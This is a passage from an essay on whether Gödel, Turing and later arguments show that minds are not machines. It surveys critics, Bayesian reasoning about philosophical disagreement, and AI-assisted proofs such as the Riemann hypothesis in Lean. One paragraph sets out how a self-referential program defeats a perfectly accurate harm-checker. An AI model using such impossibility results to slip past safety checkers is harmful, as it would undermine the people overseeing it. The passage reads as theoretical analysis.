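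They could answer that human behaviour includes a huge range of patterns, because a person with pen and paper can carry out any procedure. Someone might encrypt messages with a secret key, and no learner could predict the next message from the earlier ones. Guerzhoy considers this defence but doubts that it works. People usually write down their intermediate steps, which makes a procedure easier to learn. If the examples leave out the secret key, failing to predict the messages is neither surprising nor interesting. Another person couldn't predict them either, so the failure doesn't show that a learner falls short of human intelligence.

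van Rooij and colleagues also described their result as a lower bound, reasoning that if Ingenia fails with perfect data, real engineers with messy data must do worse. That would follow if they had only made her task easier. They made it easier by giving her perfect data, but harder by asking for a method that copes with arbitrary patterns, so real engineers may have the easier task. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. It could still turn out that nobody ever finds the right biases.

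The low standard in the theorem is also a problem for its authors, who chose it to strengthen their result, since failing at an easy task is worse than failing at a hard one. But a string of random characters is almost never something a person would say in reply to a question, and language models reply with ordinary sentences nearly every time. Existing systems therefore already exceed the standard by a wide margin, at least in written conversation.

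van Rooij and colleagues can say that the theorem concerns what happens as situations get longer and longer, and that short ones may be manageable. That is a correct reading of the theorem. It also means that success at any particular length is compatible with it, so they cannot use it to infer that a particular system must be failing. Their broader forecast does forbid something observable, namely a trained system that keeps behaving like a person when careful testers give it long, varied and unfamiliar situations. Only tests can settle that forecast, because the proof doesn't support it.

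### Accurate, trusted and human-level

In September 2025 Rina Panigrahy of Google Research and Vatsal Sharan of the University of Southern California returned to Gödel and Turing with a more modest aim than Lucas or Penrose had. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, define three properties that people might want an AI system to have:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may say "don't know" as often as it likes.
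- A group of people trust a system if they all assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all three. Suppose that A is an AI system that checks computer programs. It reads a program and answers "well-behaved", meaning that the program always stops, "not well-behaved", meaning that it doesn't, or "don't know". For simplicity, suppose that A always gives one of these answers eventually. Now take a program Q that, like the program D in the proof about the halting problem, gets A's verdict on itself and does the opposite. Q runs forever if A answers "well-behaved", and otherwise stops at once.

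An accurate A can never call Q well-behaved, because that would be a mistake. Q therefore always stops. People who trust A can follow this reasoning and conclude that Q is well-behaved. They have solved a problem that A can never solve, so A does not reason at human level.

Panigrahy and Sharan describe their proof as a restatement of Gödel's. Their contribution is the definition of trust, which separates whether a system is accurate from whether anyone assumes it is. Lucas had to explain how he knew a machine was consistent, but Panigrahy and Sharan make the corresponding assumption an explicit condition of their theorem.

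The proof also works without the simplifying assumption. In the full version, the program checks a written record of what A did instead of running A, so it cannot get stuck if A never finishes. This method also covers systems that answer partly at random, because a record of any possible run is enough.

Another version sets a time limit. The program runs A to predict whether the program itself will stop within T steps. If A's answer is no, the program stops immediately, and otherwise it runs forever. People who trust A can work out in a few lines that the program won't stop within T steps, but A cannot give that answer until it has run for nearly T steps. If T is a billion billion and A does a billion steps a second, A needs more than 30 years.

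Letting A give probabilities doesn't help either. Even if A always finishes and its stated probabilities are always within 0.25 of the correct ones, there is still a program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99 but for which A never gives an estimate. Retraining A to handle Q produces a new system, A′, and someone can write a new program that defeats A′ in the same way.

### What people outside the system can conclude

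Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not trying to separate human reasoning from AI in general. They grant that human reasoning is limited and prone to error, and that an accurate, trusted system might solve a vast number of interesting problems. They make a performance claim, but only about systems that never make a mistake and that people assume never make one. Since a mind might be a computer that sometimes errs, as Turing suggested, the theorem doesn't count against mechanism.

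Even within those limits, the advantage it gives to people has little to do with being human. A second computer program could take "A is accurate" as an axiom and conclude that Q is well-behaved. A itself could prove that *if* A is accurate, then Q always stops, but it can't prove from within that A is accurate.

A person could also be in A's position, for example a mathematician who never makes a mistake and whose colleagues all know it. Suppose one of them writes a program that sends her the question of whether it will stop, waits for her reply, and runs forever if she says that it will. If she always replies eventually, her colleagues can conclude that the program stops, but she cannot give the program that answer without being wrong. By the paper's definition she does not reason at human level, although she is a better mathematician than any of them. No individual could meet this definition,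 because it compares one system with everyone who might have a proof, including people who are allowed to assume things about that system.

The theorem follows from its definitions, so nobody could observe a system that violates it. People could observe which of the three properties a given system lacks. Today's language models make plenty of errors on ordinary questions, so the theorem does not limit what they can do.

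It would matter more to someone building a checker that has to be right every time. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result from stopping to other kinds of program behaviour, including whether a program ever does something its users have defined as harmful. A programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the harmful thing only if the checker classifies it as harmless. An accurate checker would never approve this program, so the program would never do harm. People who trusted the checker could work that out and run the program anyway, or they could refuse to run anything the checker hasn't approved and would lose very little in this case by doing so.

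## Does the lack of a settled answer count against the arguments?

Philosophers have argued about Lucas's case against mechanism for 65 years, and no anti-mechanist argument is accepted the way the halting theorem is. The computer scientist William Rapaport thinks this leaves no reason to expect AI to fail. An anti-mechanist can answer that philosophers hardly ever agree, so their disagreement here is very weak evidence against the arguments.

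### Rapaport's argument from lack of acceptance

Rapaport made his case in 2022, in a draft of his side of the planned debate with Bringsjord. In outline:

1. Computability is a mathematical notion, so only a mathematical or logical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable.
2. Nobody has produced such an argument that is generally accepted, as the proof about the halting problem is.
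3. So there is currently no reason to believe that cognition is not computable, and no reason to believe that AI will fail.

He is right that failing to find a program for something does not prove it uncomputable. But step 3 goes from "no accepted proof" to "no reason", and people often have good reasons without a proof, as do the experts who believe that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

Rapaport discusses a reason of this weaker kind. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who works on AI, asked him how slicing one corner off a solid with flat faces changes the numbers of corners, edges and faces. On a cube, the cut replaces one corner with three and adds three edges and one face. People can see this by picturing the cut, and Sloman thinks digital computers cannot replicate such spatial reasoning. Rapaport replies that AI needs to reach the same results, not to use the same method. That is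 a good reply, but he would not have needed it if only a proof could count as a reason.

Rapaport also writes in his summary that AI will fall short only if someone can show that an essential aspect of cognition is non-computable. But if there is such an aspect, AI will fall short whether or not anyone can show it.

Rapaport makes a concession a few pages later that creates a bigger problem. The claim that cognition is computable connects an informal notion with a precise one. He compares it to the Church–Turing thesis, which is that Turing machines can do everything a person can do by following a mechanical method. He quotes the logician Yuri Gurevich, who holds that a thesis connecting mathematical with non-mathematical things "cannot have a mathematical proof". Rapaport concludes that if cognition is informal, no mathematical argument can show that it is non-computable. But then nobody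 could meet the demand in step 1 even if cognition were non-computable, so the fact that nobody has met it is not evidence either way about whether cognition is computable.

As a way out, he suggests defining one aspect of cognition precisely and proving that it is uncomputable. This makes a proof possible, but someone would still have to show that people have the ability as defined. For example, mathematicians have proved that no program computes every value of the busy beaver function. Bringsjord's opponents accept that proof but deny that people can compute every value either.

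The Church–Turing thesis is therefore a fairer comparison than the halting theorem, because it also connects mathematics with a claim about people. Nearly all logicians accept it without a proof. Turing's analysis of a clerk at work helped persuade them, and nobody has found a counterexample in 90 years. Since an argument of this kind can win agreement, the anti-mechanist arguments' failure to do so is some evidence against them.

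### The logicians' verdict

The Gödelian arguments have less support among logicians than "unsettled" suggests. Rapaport says that most logicians think Lucas and Penrose are wrong. Raatikainen lists critics going back to Gödel and Turing, and writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that there is wide consensus that such arguments fail. Rucker (2020), in *A Note on the Lucas Argument*, calls Lucas's argument "a thoroughly dead horse". These are experts' impressions rather than poll results.

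Some of the critics would have liked the arguments to succeed. Gödel and Feferman both thought mechanism was false, but Gödel did not think his theorems refuted it, and Penrose's argument did not persuade Feferman. Bringsjord, who believes that people hypercompute, co-wrote a refutation of Penrose in 2000. Their verdicts deserve extra weight because a bias toward mechanism can't explain them.

The critics do not all agree about what is wrong, though. The Princeton philosopher John Burgess wrote, in an essay for a volume marking Gödel's centenary, that the consensus among logicians is that the argument is fallacious. The least one could say for Lucas and Penrose, he added in an often-quoted remark, was that there was no unanimity about "where precisely the fallacy in their argument lies". He counted at least three points where one could attack it.

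The proposed flaws vary a lot. Putnam said that Lucas needs to know the machine is consistent. Benacerraf said that people might be machines without knowing which ones, and Lewis said that Lucas cannot check everything he claims to be able to produce. Bundy (1990), in *On the Nature of Mathematical Judgement*, found an ambiguity in what Penrose meant by a procedure for forming mathematical judgements. Megill, in *Are We Paraconsistent?*, argued that Lucas and Penrose show at most that people either are not Turing machines or use a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hutton objected in 1976 that there is always some chance that people are inconsistent, so they would be claiming infallibility if they insisted they were consistent.

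In his 1990 talk, Lucas said the wide disagreement among his critics increasingly persuaded him that he was "not entirely wrong". Each critic, he said, attacked a different point and accepted the points the others attacked.

Suppose an argument has three premises and three critics, and each critic rejects a different premise and accepts the other two. Two of the three critics then accept any given premise, but all three reject the argument. Lucas is in effect counting votes premise by premise. But an argument fails if even one premise is false, so someone can have good reason to reject it without knowing which premise is false. For example, if three independent premises each have a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%.

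The variety of objections would matter more if they contradicted one another, because then some critics would have to be mistaken. A few do conflict. Megill takes seriously the idea that people are machines that tolerate contradictions, while Raatikainen thinks that what people can prove with mathematical certainty is consistent by definition. But most of the objections are compatible, and several depend on the same gap in Lucas's argument. He has to know that the machine is consistent, and critics differ mainly about how to describe his failure to show this. Raatikainen calls this the standard objection. The variety also suggests that the critics examined the argument independently, which makes their shared verdict more reliable.

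Critics can't always dismiss an argument without saying what is wrong with it. People were sure that Achilles would overtake the tortoise long before anyone could explain what was wrong with Zeno's argument that he never would, because they had seen fast runners overtake slow ones. Nobody has similarly observed that the mind is a machine, so Lucas's critics need to identify an actual flaw in his argument, and the gap about consistency is one.

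### Did the critics misread Lucas?

Lucas also complained that his critics attacked arguments he had never made. Penrose had blamed himself for not explaining things more clearly when reviewers misunderstood his first book. In his 1996 talk, subtitled "Turn Over the Page", Lucas called this charitable but "quite untrue". He thought most critics had not read either of them carefully, and had presented as fatal some objections that he and Penrose had already answered. He was especially annoyed by critics who thought he claimed that the mind is better than all computers put together, which he had expressly denied.

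Lucas had some grounds for complaint. Rucker's note gets his first name wrong and says that he argued from Gödel's second theorem, when he argued from the first. But his best critics, such as Putnam and Benacerraf, knew what he had said.

Raatikainen suggests another reason why people talked past each other. Lucas sometimes claims that the mind can prove the Gödel sentence of any consistent formal system. When critics press him, he tends to retreat to the much weaker claim that the mind is not equivalent to one particular system a mechanist has specified. A critic who has refuted the strong claim can then appear to have missed the point.

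### What sixty years without agreement can show

Bayes' rule is a way of working out how much a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence in a claim. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The rule is

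odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the rule. Suppose someone initially gives an anti-mechanist argument a 20% chance of being sound, so the odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Suppose also that a sound argument would have a 0.2 probability of going 60 years without general acceptance, as this one has, and an unsound argument would have a 0.95 probability. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.95, or about 0.21. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives odds of about 0.053, which is a probability of 5%.

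In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such arguments, 200 are sound and 800 are unsound. After 60 years, 40 of the sound ones and 760 of the unsound ones still lack acceptance. Someone who picks one of the 800 unaccepted arguments at random has a 5% chance of picking a sound one.

Now suppose that sound philosophical arguments stay disputed with probability 0.8 instead of 0.2. After 60 years, 160 sound arguments and 760 unsound ones lack acceptance, so about 17% of the unaccepted arguments are sound. The long dispute has therefore hardly changed the probability that an argument is sound.

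Both calculations use only the fact that the argument lacks general acceptance. If most experts have studied the argument and rejected it, that is stronger evidence against it. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that most experts would study and reject one in ten sound arguments and eight in ten unsound ones.

| Illustration | Probability of the evidence if the argument is sound | Probability if it is unsound | A starting figure of 20% becomes |
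|---|---|---|---|
| No general acceptance; sound arguments usually win agreement | 0.2 | 0.95 | 5% |
| No general acceptance; sound arguments usually stay disputed | 0.8 | 0.95 | about 17% |
| Most experts reject the argument | 0.1 | 0.8 | about 3% |

So the answer depends on how often sound arguments of the same kind win agreement, and on what someone already knows. A person who has worked through Putnam's objection and found it correct has a direct reason to reject Lucas's argument. Learning that many logicians reject the argument because of the same objection adds some reassurance that the person has not made a mistake, but it is not an entirely separate reason.

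### How often philosophers come to agree

Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, compared two lists of problems. David Hilbert set mathematicians 23 problems in 1900, and by 2014 they had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912, and philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of its problems. In a 2009 survey of philosophers on thirty questions, only one answer, that there is an external world and scepticism about it is wrong, had more than 80% support. On 23 of the questions, even the most popular answer had less than 60%. *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, published in January 2026, similarly notes that professional philosophers have published more and more without converging on the big questions.

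Chalmers's explanation is that a mathematical proof starts from axioms that everyone accepts, while a philosophical argument nearly always has a premise that opponents can deny without giving up much else. Starting from a theorem doesn't solve this problem, because the philosopher still needs a premise that connects the theorem to the philosophical question, and opponents can deny that premise. Critics of the Gödelian arguments, for example, accept Gödel's theorems but deny that people can always tell whether a formal system is consistent.

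According to Chalmers, such arguments typically lead to "sophisticated disagreement". People whose view comes under attack give up the crude version and keep a more careful one. Mechanists did this when they adopted Benacerraf's suggestion that people may be machines but unable to find out which machines they are.

Philosophers also seldom change their minds. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) compared the answers of people who took both their 2009 and 2020 surveys. Support for most views rose or fell by less than two percentage points. If that is typical, even a sound argument might not be widely accepted until there is a new generation of philosophers. All this makes 0.8 look more realistic than 0.2 for a typical philosophical argument.

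But philosophers do sometimes agree, especially that a view is wrong. Chalmers asked online for arguments that nearly all philosophers think establish their conclusions, and most of the suggestions were arguments against fairly specific views. They included Russell's refutation of a basic law in Frege's logic and Gödel's argument against some versions of formalism, roughly the view that mathematics is manipulating symbols by rules. "The mind is not a machine" is also a negative claim, but mechanism, the view it rejects, is much less specific than most of the views on the list.

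The disputes that remain in philosophy are also a biased sample. Chalmers points out that when people find a way to settle a philosophical question, they often stop calling it philosophy, as happened with much of physics, psychology and logic. Turing's argument about what a clerk can calculate now belongs to computer science. Looking only at arguments that philosophers still dispute therefore leads people to underestimate how often sound arguments settle a question.

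A lack of agreement also counts more against an argument when much of it is mathematics. In 1990 Lucas said his own argument combined "a hard negative argument", which would force a mechanist to give up a particular machine, with "a hand-waving positive argument", meant to convince intelligent bystanders that something similar would work against any other machine. Logicians can check the hard part like a proof, and they found that it works only if Lucas knows the machine is consistent. They have also examined exact versions of Penrose's second argument, which are either invalid or depend on premises that a mechanist can reject. A sound argument that experts can check this way should not take 60 years to win them over, so the slow pace of philosophy is a poor excuse for the Gödelian arguments.

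The lack of a settled answer is easier to excuse for Bringsjord's argument. It depends on the premise that people who can find one busy beaver value can eventually find the next, and no one has a way of checking that for every value. There are other reasons to doubt the premise, but the lack of agreement about it shows little by itself.

### What philosophers think about minds and machines

Philosophers' opinion is not against every anti-mechanist argument. In 2020 Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take their survey, and 1,785 completed it. No question covered Lucas or Penrose, but several covered related topics. The figures below count everyone who accepted an answer or leaned towards it, and leave out those who gave some other answer.

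| Question | Most popular answer | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Does Searle's Chinese room understand Chinese? | No, 67.1% | Yes, 17.8% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes, 51.9% | No, 32.1% |
| Will some future AI systems be conscious? | Yes, 39.2% | No, 26.8% |
| Would a person survive if a digital emulation replaced their brain? | No, 54.2% | Yes, 27.5% |

Searle's verdict on the room thus has nearly four times as many supporters as opponents. If the logicians' rejection of Lucas's argument counts against it, this support should count in Searle's favour. But the question was only whether the room understands, and someone can agree with Searle about that without accepting that no program could produce understanding. Far fewer philosophers ruled out conscious AI than denied that the room understands. This may be partly because understanding and consciousness are different, or because some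 respondents imagined AI running on something other than digital computers. Even so, the difference suggests that many philosophers who share Searle's intuition do not accept his general conclusion.

The figures on whether the mind is physical are even less informative about mechanism. Penrose thinks the mind is physical but rejects mechanism because he thinks physics includes something non-computable. Lucas, by contrast, called himself a dualist about explanation, meaning that people explain natural events by regularities but the actions of rational agents by their reasons.

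Other groups give different answers. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median expert gave a 90% probability that a computer with subjective experience is possible in principle, and a 65% probability that someone will create one by 2100. This survey is more recent than Bourget and Chalmers's, but people who choose to study digital minds may be more inclined to think them possible, so the difference between the surveys doesn't show that expert opinion has changed.

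### Whether to give way to people who disagree

Even if a survey measured opinion perfectly, someone who finds an argument convincing would still have to decide how much other people's opinions should matter. Philosophers discuss this question in terms of epistemic peers, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In David Christensen's example, two friends who are equally reliable at arithmetic each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, so each should clearly become less confident in their answer.

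On conciliatory views, disagreement in philosophy should have the same effect, so people who learn that their peers disagree should move towards their peers' opinion. On steadfast views, someone who has in fact reasoned well may keep believing the conclusion, even though an equally able person has rejected the same reasoning.

Peter van Inwagen's work suggests the strong conciliatory claim that when experts disagree enough, none of them knows the answer. Chalmers doubts this, saying he would still know that he is conscious however many of his peers denied that consciousness exists. But he accepts that a community cannot collectively know something while its experts seriously disagree about it.

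Some philosophers go further than van Inwagen. According to reliability pessimism, a view described in *Epistemic progress despite systematic disagreement*, the best explanation of lasting disagreement is that some or most of the people involved are unreliable. On this view, nobody can tell who is reliable, so no philosophical judgement is justified. If this is right, it undermines confident mechanists as much as confident anti-mechanists. But philosophers also disagree about reliability pessimism, so by its own standard nobody is justified in believing it.

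A conciliatory philosopher would say that Lucas should have lost a lot of confidence, since most of the people who understood the logic best thought he was wrong. A steadfast philosopher would let him keep his view only if his argument was good, so he could not use the steadfast view to show that it was. Readers who cannot follow Gödel's proof are not the logicians' peers and have good reason to trust them about what follows from it. Logicians have less authority over premises about people, such as Gödel's belief that human reason would not pose questions it could never answer.

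In Bourget and Chalmers's survey of philosophers, 70.2% said that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19.4% said they cannot. So Lucas might have been reasonable to keep defending his argument, even if it was unsound.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel notes in *AI and Consciousness* (2025) that many leading experts think there is a substantial chance of conscious AI before long. He says that they might be wrong, but it is implausible that they are *obviously* wrong. The same reasoning applies to the logicians. Anyone who thinks that nearly all of them have overlooked a simple proof that the mind is not a machine is probably mistaken.

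### The argument and its conclusion

A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so doubts about an anti-mechanist argument should not turn into equal confidence in mechanism. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that someone gives an argument a 20% chance of being sound. This person also thinks that if it is unsound, there is still a 30% chance that mechanism is false for some other reason. The total probability that mechanism is false is then

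0.2 + (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.44.

If the long dispute lowers the chance that the argument is sound to 5%, the total becomes

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.3) = 0.335.

Although confidence in the argument has fallen by three quarters, the probability that mechanism is false has fallen by only about a quarter. Even if the argument were certainly unsound, that probability would still be 30%.

The failure of so many attempts to refute mechanism is strong evidence for it only if someone would probably have found a convincing proof by now had mechanism been false. There is little reason to expect that, because people could have a non-computable ability and never be able to prove it. Rapaport allows that a mathematical proof may be impossible, and Koellner studied a precise theory of truth and provability in which neither half of Gödel's disjunction can be settled.

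Mechanism has no accepted proof either, so if a claim needed one to be worth believing, there would be no reason to believe mechanism. Rapaport writes that cognition has "by no means been shown to be fully computable". His reasoning also implies that nobody could prove mathematically that it is, because the claim equates an informal notion with a formal one. Reinhardt and Carlson showed that mechanism is consistent with certain principles about an ideal mathematician, but that doesn't show mechanism is true.

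Rapaport avoids this result by treating mechanism as a working hypothesis, which he thinks is reasonable because researchers have already shown that many aspects of cognition are computable. This approach is sensible, but it relies on evidence short of proof, and anti-mechanists may do the same.

The hypothesis also has to be open to refutation. When someone claims that a feature of the mind is not computable, Rapaport recommends first asking whether it is essential to cognition. He suggests that the felt quality of experience may be a side effect of what a brain is made of. He may be right about experience, but if mechanists treated every ability that computers turned out to lack as inessential, mechanism would be true by definition. They therefore need to say in advance which abilities are essential. Each of those abilities that computers are shown to have would then support mechanism.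 No number of such successes would prove that every human ability is computable, but mechanism would be false if people had even one ability that no program could reproduce.

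## What AI progress tests and what it leaves untouched

Anti-mechanists have to say in advance which abilities matter, because AI progress can test an argument only if the argument implies that computers will fail at something.

### What each argument rules out

In the table, "refuted" means that a computer has done what the argument rules out. "Weakened" means that the events were less likely if the argument is right than if it is wrong, and "untouched" means that they were about equally likely either way. An untouched argument can still be a bad one for reasons that don't depend on AI progress, such as Putnam's objection to Lucas.

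Penrose has two rows because his books support two claims. The strict claim is that no program captures everything mathematicians can in principle prove. The looser claim is that finding deep mathematics takes a kind of insight that no computation can supply.

| Argument | What it says a computer cannot do | What has happened by December 2026 | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descartes, 17th century | Arrange words to fit the meaning of what people say to it | Language models do this routinely | Refuted |
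| Lucas, 1961 | Produce every arithmetical truth that a person can see | Computers have proved deep theorems, but a consistent system still cannot prove its own Gödel sentence | Untouched |
| Dreyfus, 1965 and 1972 | Master chess, translation or everyday conversation, if it is digital | Digital computers do all three well, mostly without hand-written rules | Refuted about digital computers, supported about hand-written rules |
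| Searle, 1980 | Understand anything just by running a program | Performance has improved enormously | Untouched |
| Penrose, strict claim | Match everything that mathematicians can in principle prove | As for Lucas | Untouched |
| Penrose, looser claim | Find deep mathematics, because that takes non-computable insight | AI systems have proved famous conjectures, with varying amounts of human help | Weakened |
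| Bringsjord, 2006 | Work out every busy beaver value, as people supposedly can | People and software have settled five states, and nobody has settled six | Untouched |
| Landgrebe and Smith, 2022 and 2025 | Master human language, or have general intelligence | Language models converse at length on almost any subject | Refuted about conversation, weakened about general intelligence |
| van Rooij and colleagues, 2024 | Learn human-like behaviour from examples in a realistic time | Trained systems write much as people do | Theorem untouched, forecast weakened |
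| Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025 | Be accurate, trusted and human-level all at once | Nothing relevant, since the result follows from definitions | Untouched |

Arguments that named a task we could observe a computer attempting have fared badly. Lucas, Bringsjord and the strict version of Penrose make claims about infinitely many problems, so no finite list of successes can contradict them. Searle's claim is not about performance. The most new evidence in 2026 concerned the looser claim about insight.

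### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeta function in 1859. For any number s greater than 1, this function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part). The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½.

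The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A number near n has roughly a 1 in ln n chance of being prime, and adding up these chances estimates how many primes there are below any limit. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is never wrong by much more than the square root of the limit. Below a trillion, for example, there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the estimate is off by about 38,000.

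Levent Alpöge, who works as a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the help of Claude, the company's AI model, and made the proof public on 20 November 2026. He published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and no conventional paper. The next day the developers and users of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved that statement, and that several independently written checkers accepted the proof. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland recorded his own checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and the fastest checker took just over three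 minutes to check its nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems.

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he tested this version too and it passed every check.

The one job left for people was to read about twenty lines of definitions and statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains that a proof checker can confirm that the code proves a theorem, but not that the theorem is what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. If the clause excluding the zeros at −2, −4 and so on were missing, for instance, the statement would be false.

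No program can prove that a formal statement matches an informal idea, but that doesn't show that only a mind can check the match, because people can't prove it either. They read the lines and form a judgement, sometimes wrongly, and a language model can do that too.

### How much of the work was Claude's

In an account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two quite different techniques that worked together in a simplified setting, and that he found the corresponding setting for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

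He gave an example. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov had found a new way to prove an analogue of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. His method uses a function that is zero at certain points "with multiplicity", meaning that its derivatives are zero there too. Whole numbers have no obvious derivatives, so nobody knew how to transfer the method. Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using about √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge thought this one line would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

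Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude, says that he chose the direction and that Claude contributed ideas as well as labour.

People contributed much less to some of the year's other results. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. It took one attempt, according to ejhong in *The Erdos Unit Distance Problem and Penrose "Understanding"*.

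In October OpenAI released hundreds of results together. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, counts 706. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta's figure of 377, most of them from a single prompt. One result was a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which states that no zero of the zeta function other than −2, −4 and so on has a real part more than 3/8 from ½. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, says this weaker version already had most of the full hypothesis's consequences for number theory.

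### Why the strict Gödelian claim survives

Lean's rules and its three standard axioms make up a formal system, L. The released proof shows that the Riemann hypothesis is a theorem of L.

If the formal system L is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that no proof in L can establish, whether a person or a machine writes the proof. Lucas claimed only that each machine is unable to prove at least one truth that he can see. Proving the Riemann hypothesis in L, or even a thousand more theorems, wouldn't make the Gödel sentence provable there.

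Claude is not L, so it may still be able to establish L's Gödel sentence. A language model can argue that L is consistent, for much the same reasons that people give, then take this as a new axiom and derive the sentence. Lucas could answer that Claude is a machine too and must have a Gödel sentence of its own, though Putnam's point about programs that revise their conclusions makes that doubtful. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis does not affect this dispute.

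Gödel's second theorem did come up in the checking of proofs. Bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check on proofs, had in the past caused it to accept proofs of 0 = 1. *Riemann con leche* (2026) is Lean developer Joachim Breitner's account of how he set out in the summer of 2026 to build a checker with a proof of its own reliability, because AI models had become very good at finding such bugs. In an early attempt, he interpreted every Lean expression as a set and had the program justify each step by showing that the corresponding statement about sets was true.

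A checker that never accepts a false proof never accepts a proof of 0 = 1. If it also accepts every correct Lean proof, then proving it reliable proves that L is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent L cannot prove its own consistency, so the proof of reliability needs an assumption from outside L. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore describe the guarantee as holding "relative to set theory". People did have to trust something that L could not prove, as Lucas might point out. But rather than simply seeing that Lean was safe, they looked for bugs, compared independent programs and proved what they could from assumptions they already trusted, and a machine can do all of that.

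The Riemann hypothesis is at least the right kind of statement to test Penrose, because it is equivalent to a P-sentence, a statement that some computation never halts. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that the hypothesis is true exactly when, for every whole number n ≥ 1,

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) ln Hₙ,

where σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n, and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 12 the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28, and the right side is about 28.3. A program could test every n in turn and stop if it found an exception. The hypothesis is true if and only if that program runs forever.

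Until November nobody knew whether ordinary axioms were enough to prove this. If the program runs forever, L might still have been unable to prove it, and mathematicians would then have needed a new axiom. That would have given Penrose a far better example than any he has offered. Lean's standard axioms turned out to be enough. But Penrose's strict claim is about all the P-sentences that people could ever establish, so losing one possible example doesn't refute it.

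### Why the looser claim loses ground

If deep mathematics takes non-computable insight, computers should be good at calculation and routine steps but get stuck when a proof needs a new idea. The Riemann hypothesis was widely thought to need one. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao told an interviewer in March 2026 that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

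The result is also stronger evidence because people had picked the problem in advance. AI companies can try thousands of open problems and announce the ones they solve, so a list of successes may only show which problems suited computers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, raised this objection to earlier results, but said it no longer applied because the Riemann hypothesis was the challenge people had most often named beforehand.

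A blind search could not have found the proof either. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols, and even the shortened proof has tens of thousands of lines. Alpöge and Claude must have been able to tell promising ideas from hopeless ones. If Claude did a large part of this, as Alpöge says, then a computation did a large part of what people call insight when mathematicians do it.

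A defender can answer that Claude learned from centuries of human mathematics. If people used non-computable insight to produce that work, a computer might learn to imitate the results without having the insight. This is a serious reply, and it would be interesting to see how far a system could get from axioms alone, as AlphaZero started from the rules of chess. But a defender who answers this way gives up the prediction, because they accept that a program trained on existing mathematics can solve problems that no mathematician had solved. The supposed non-computable ingredient then no longer explains what computers cannot do.

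Another defence sets a higher standard for AI. After the Erdős result, ejhong asked several AI models what Penrose might still regard as beyond computers. Claude Opus answered that his claim concerned the ability to keep finding new insights, which does not look computable even though any single insight does once someone has written it down. Opus suggested watching for an AI that creates a new framework, as Alexander Grothendieck did in geometry with his theory of schemes.

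That is Opus's reconstruction, not Penrose's own test, but it is a reasonable performance claim, and a computer could meet it. It helps anti-mechanists less than it seems to, because inventing a framework usually means finding good definitions, which doesn't require going beyond a formal system. Mathematicians define schemes inside ordinary set theory, for example, and Mathlib contains the definition. It is hard to say whether the Riemann proof contains such a framework while mathematicians are still working out what is in it.

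### How far the odds should move

The likelihood ratio, introduced earlier with Bayes' rule, helps show how the strict and looser claims differ. All the probabilities here are illustrative.

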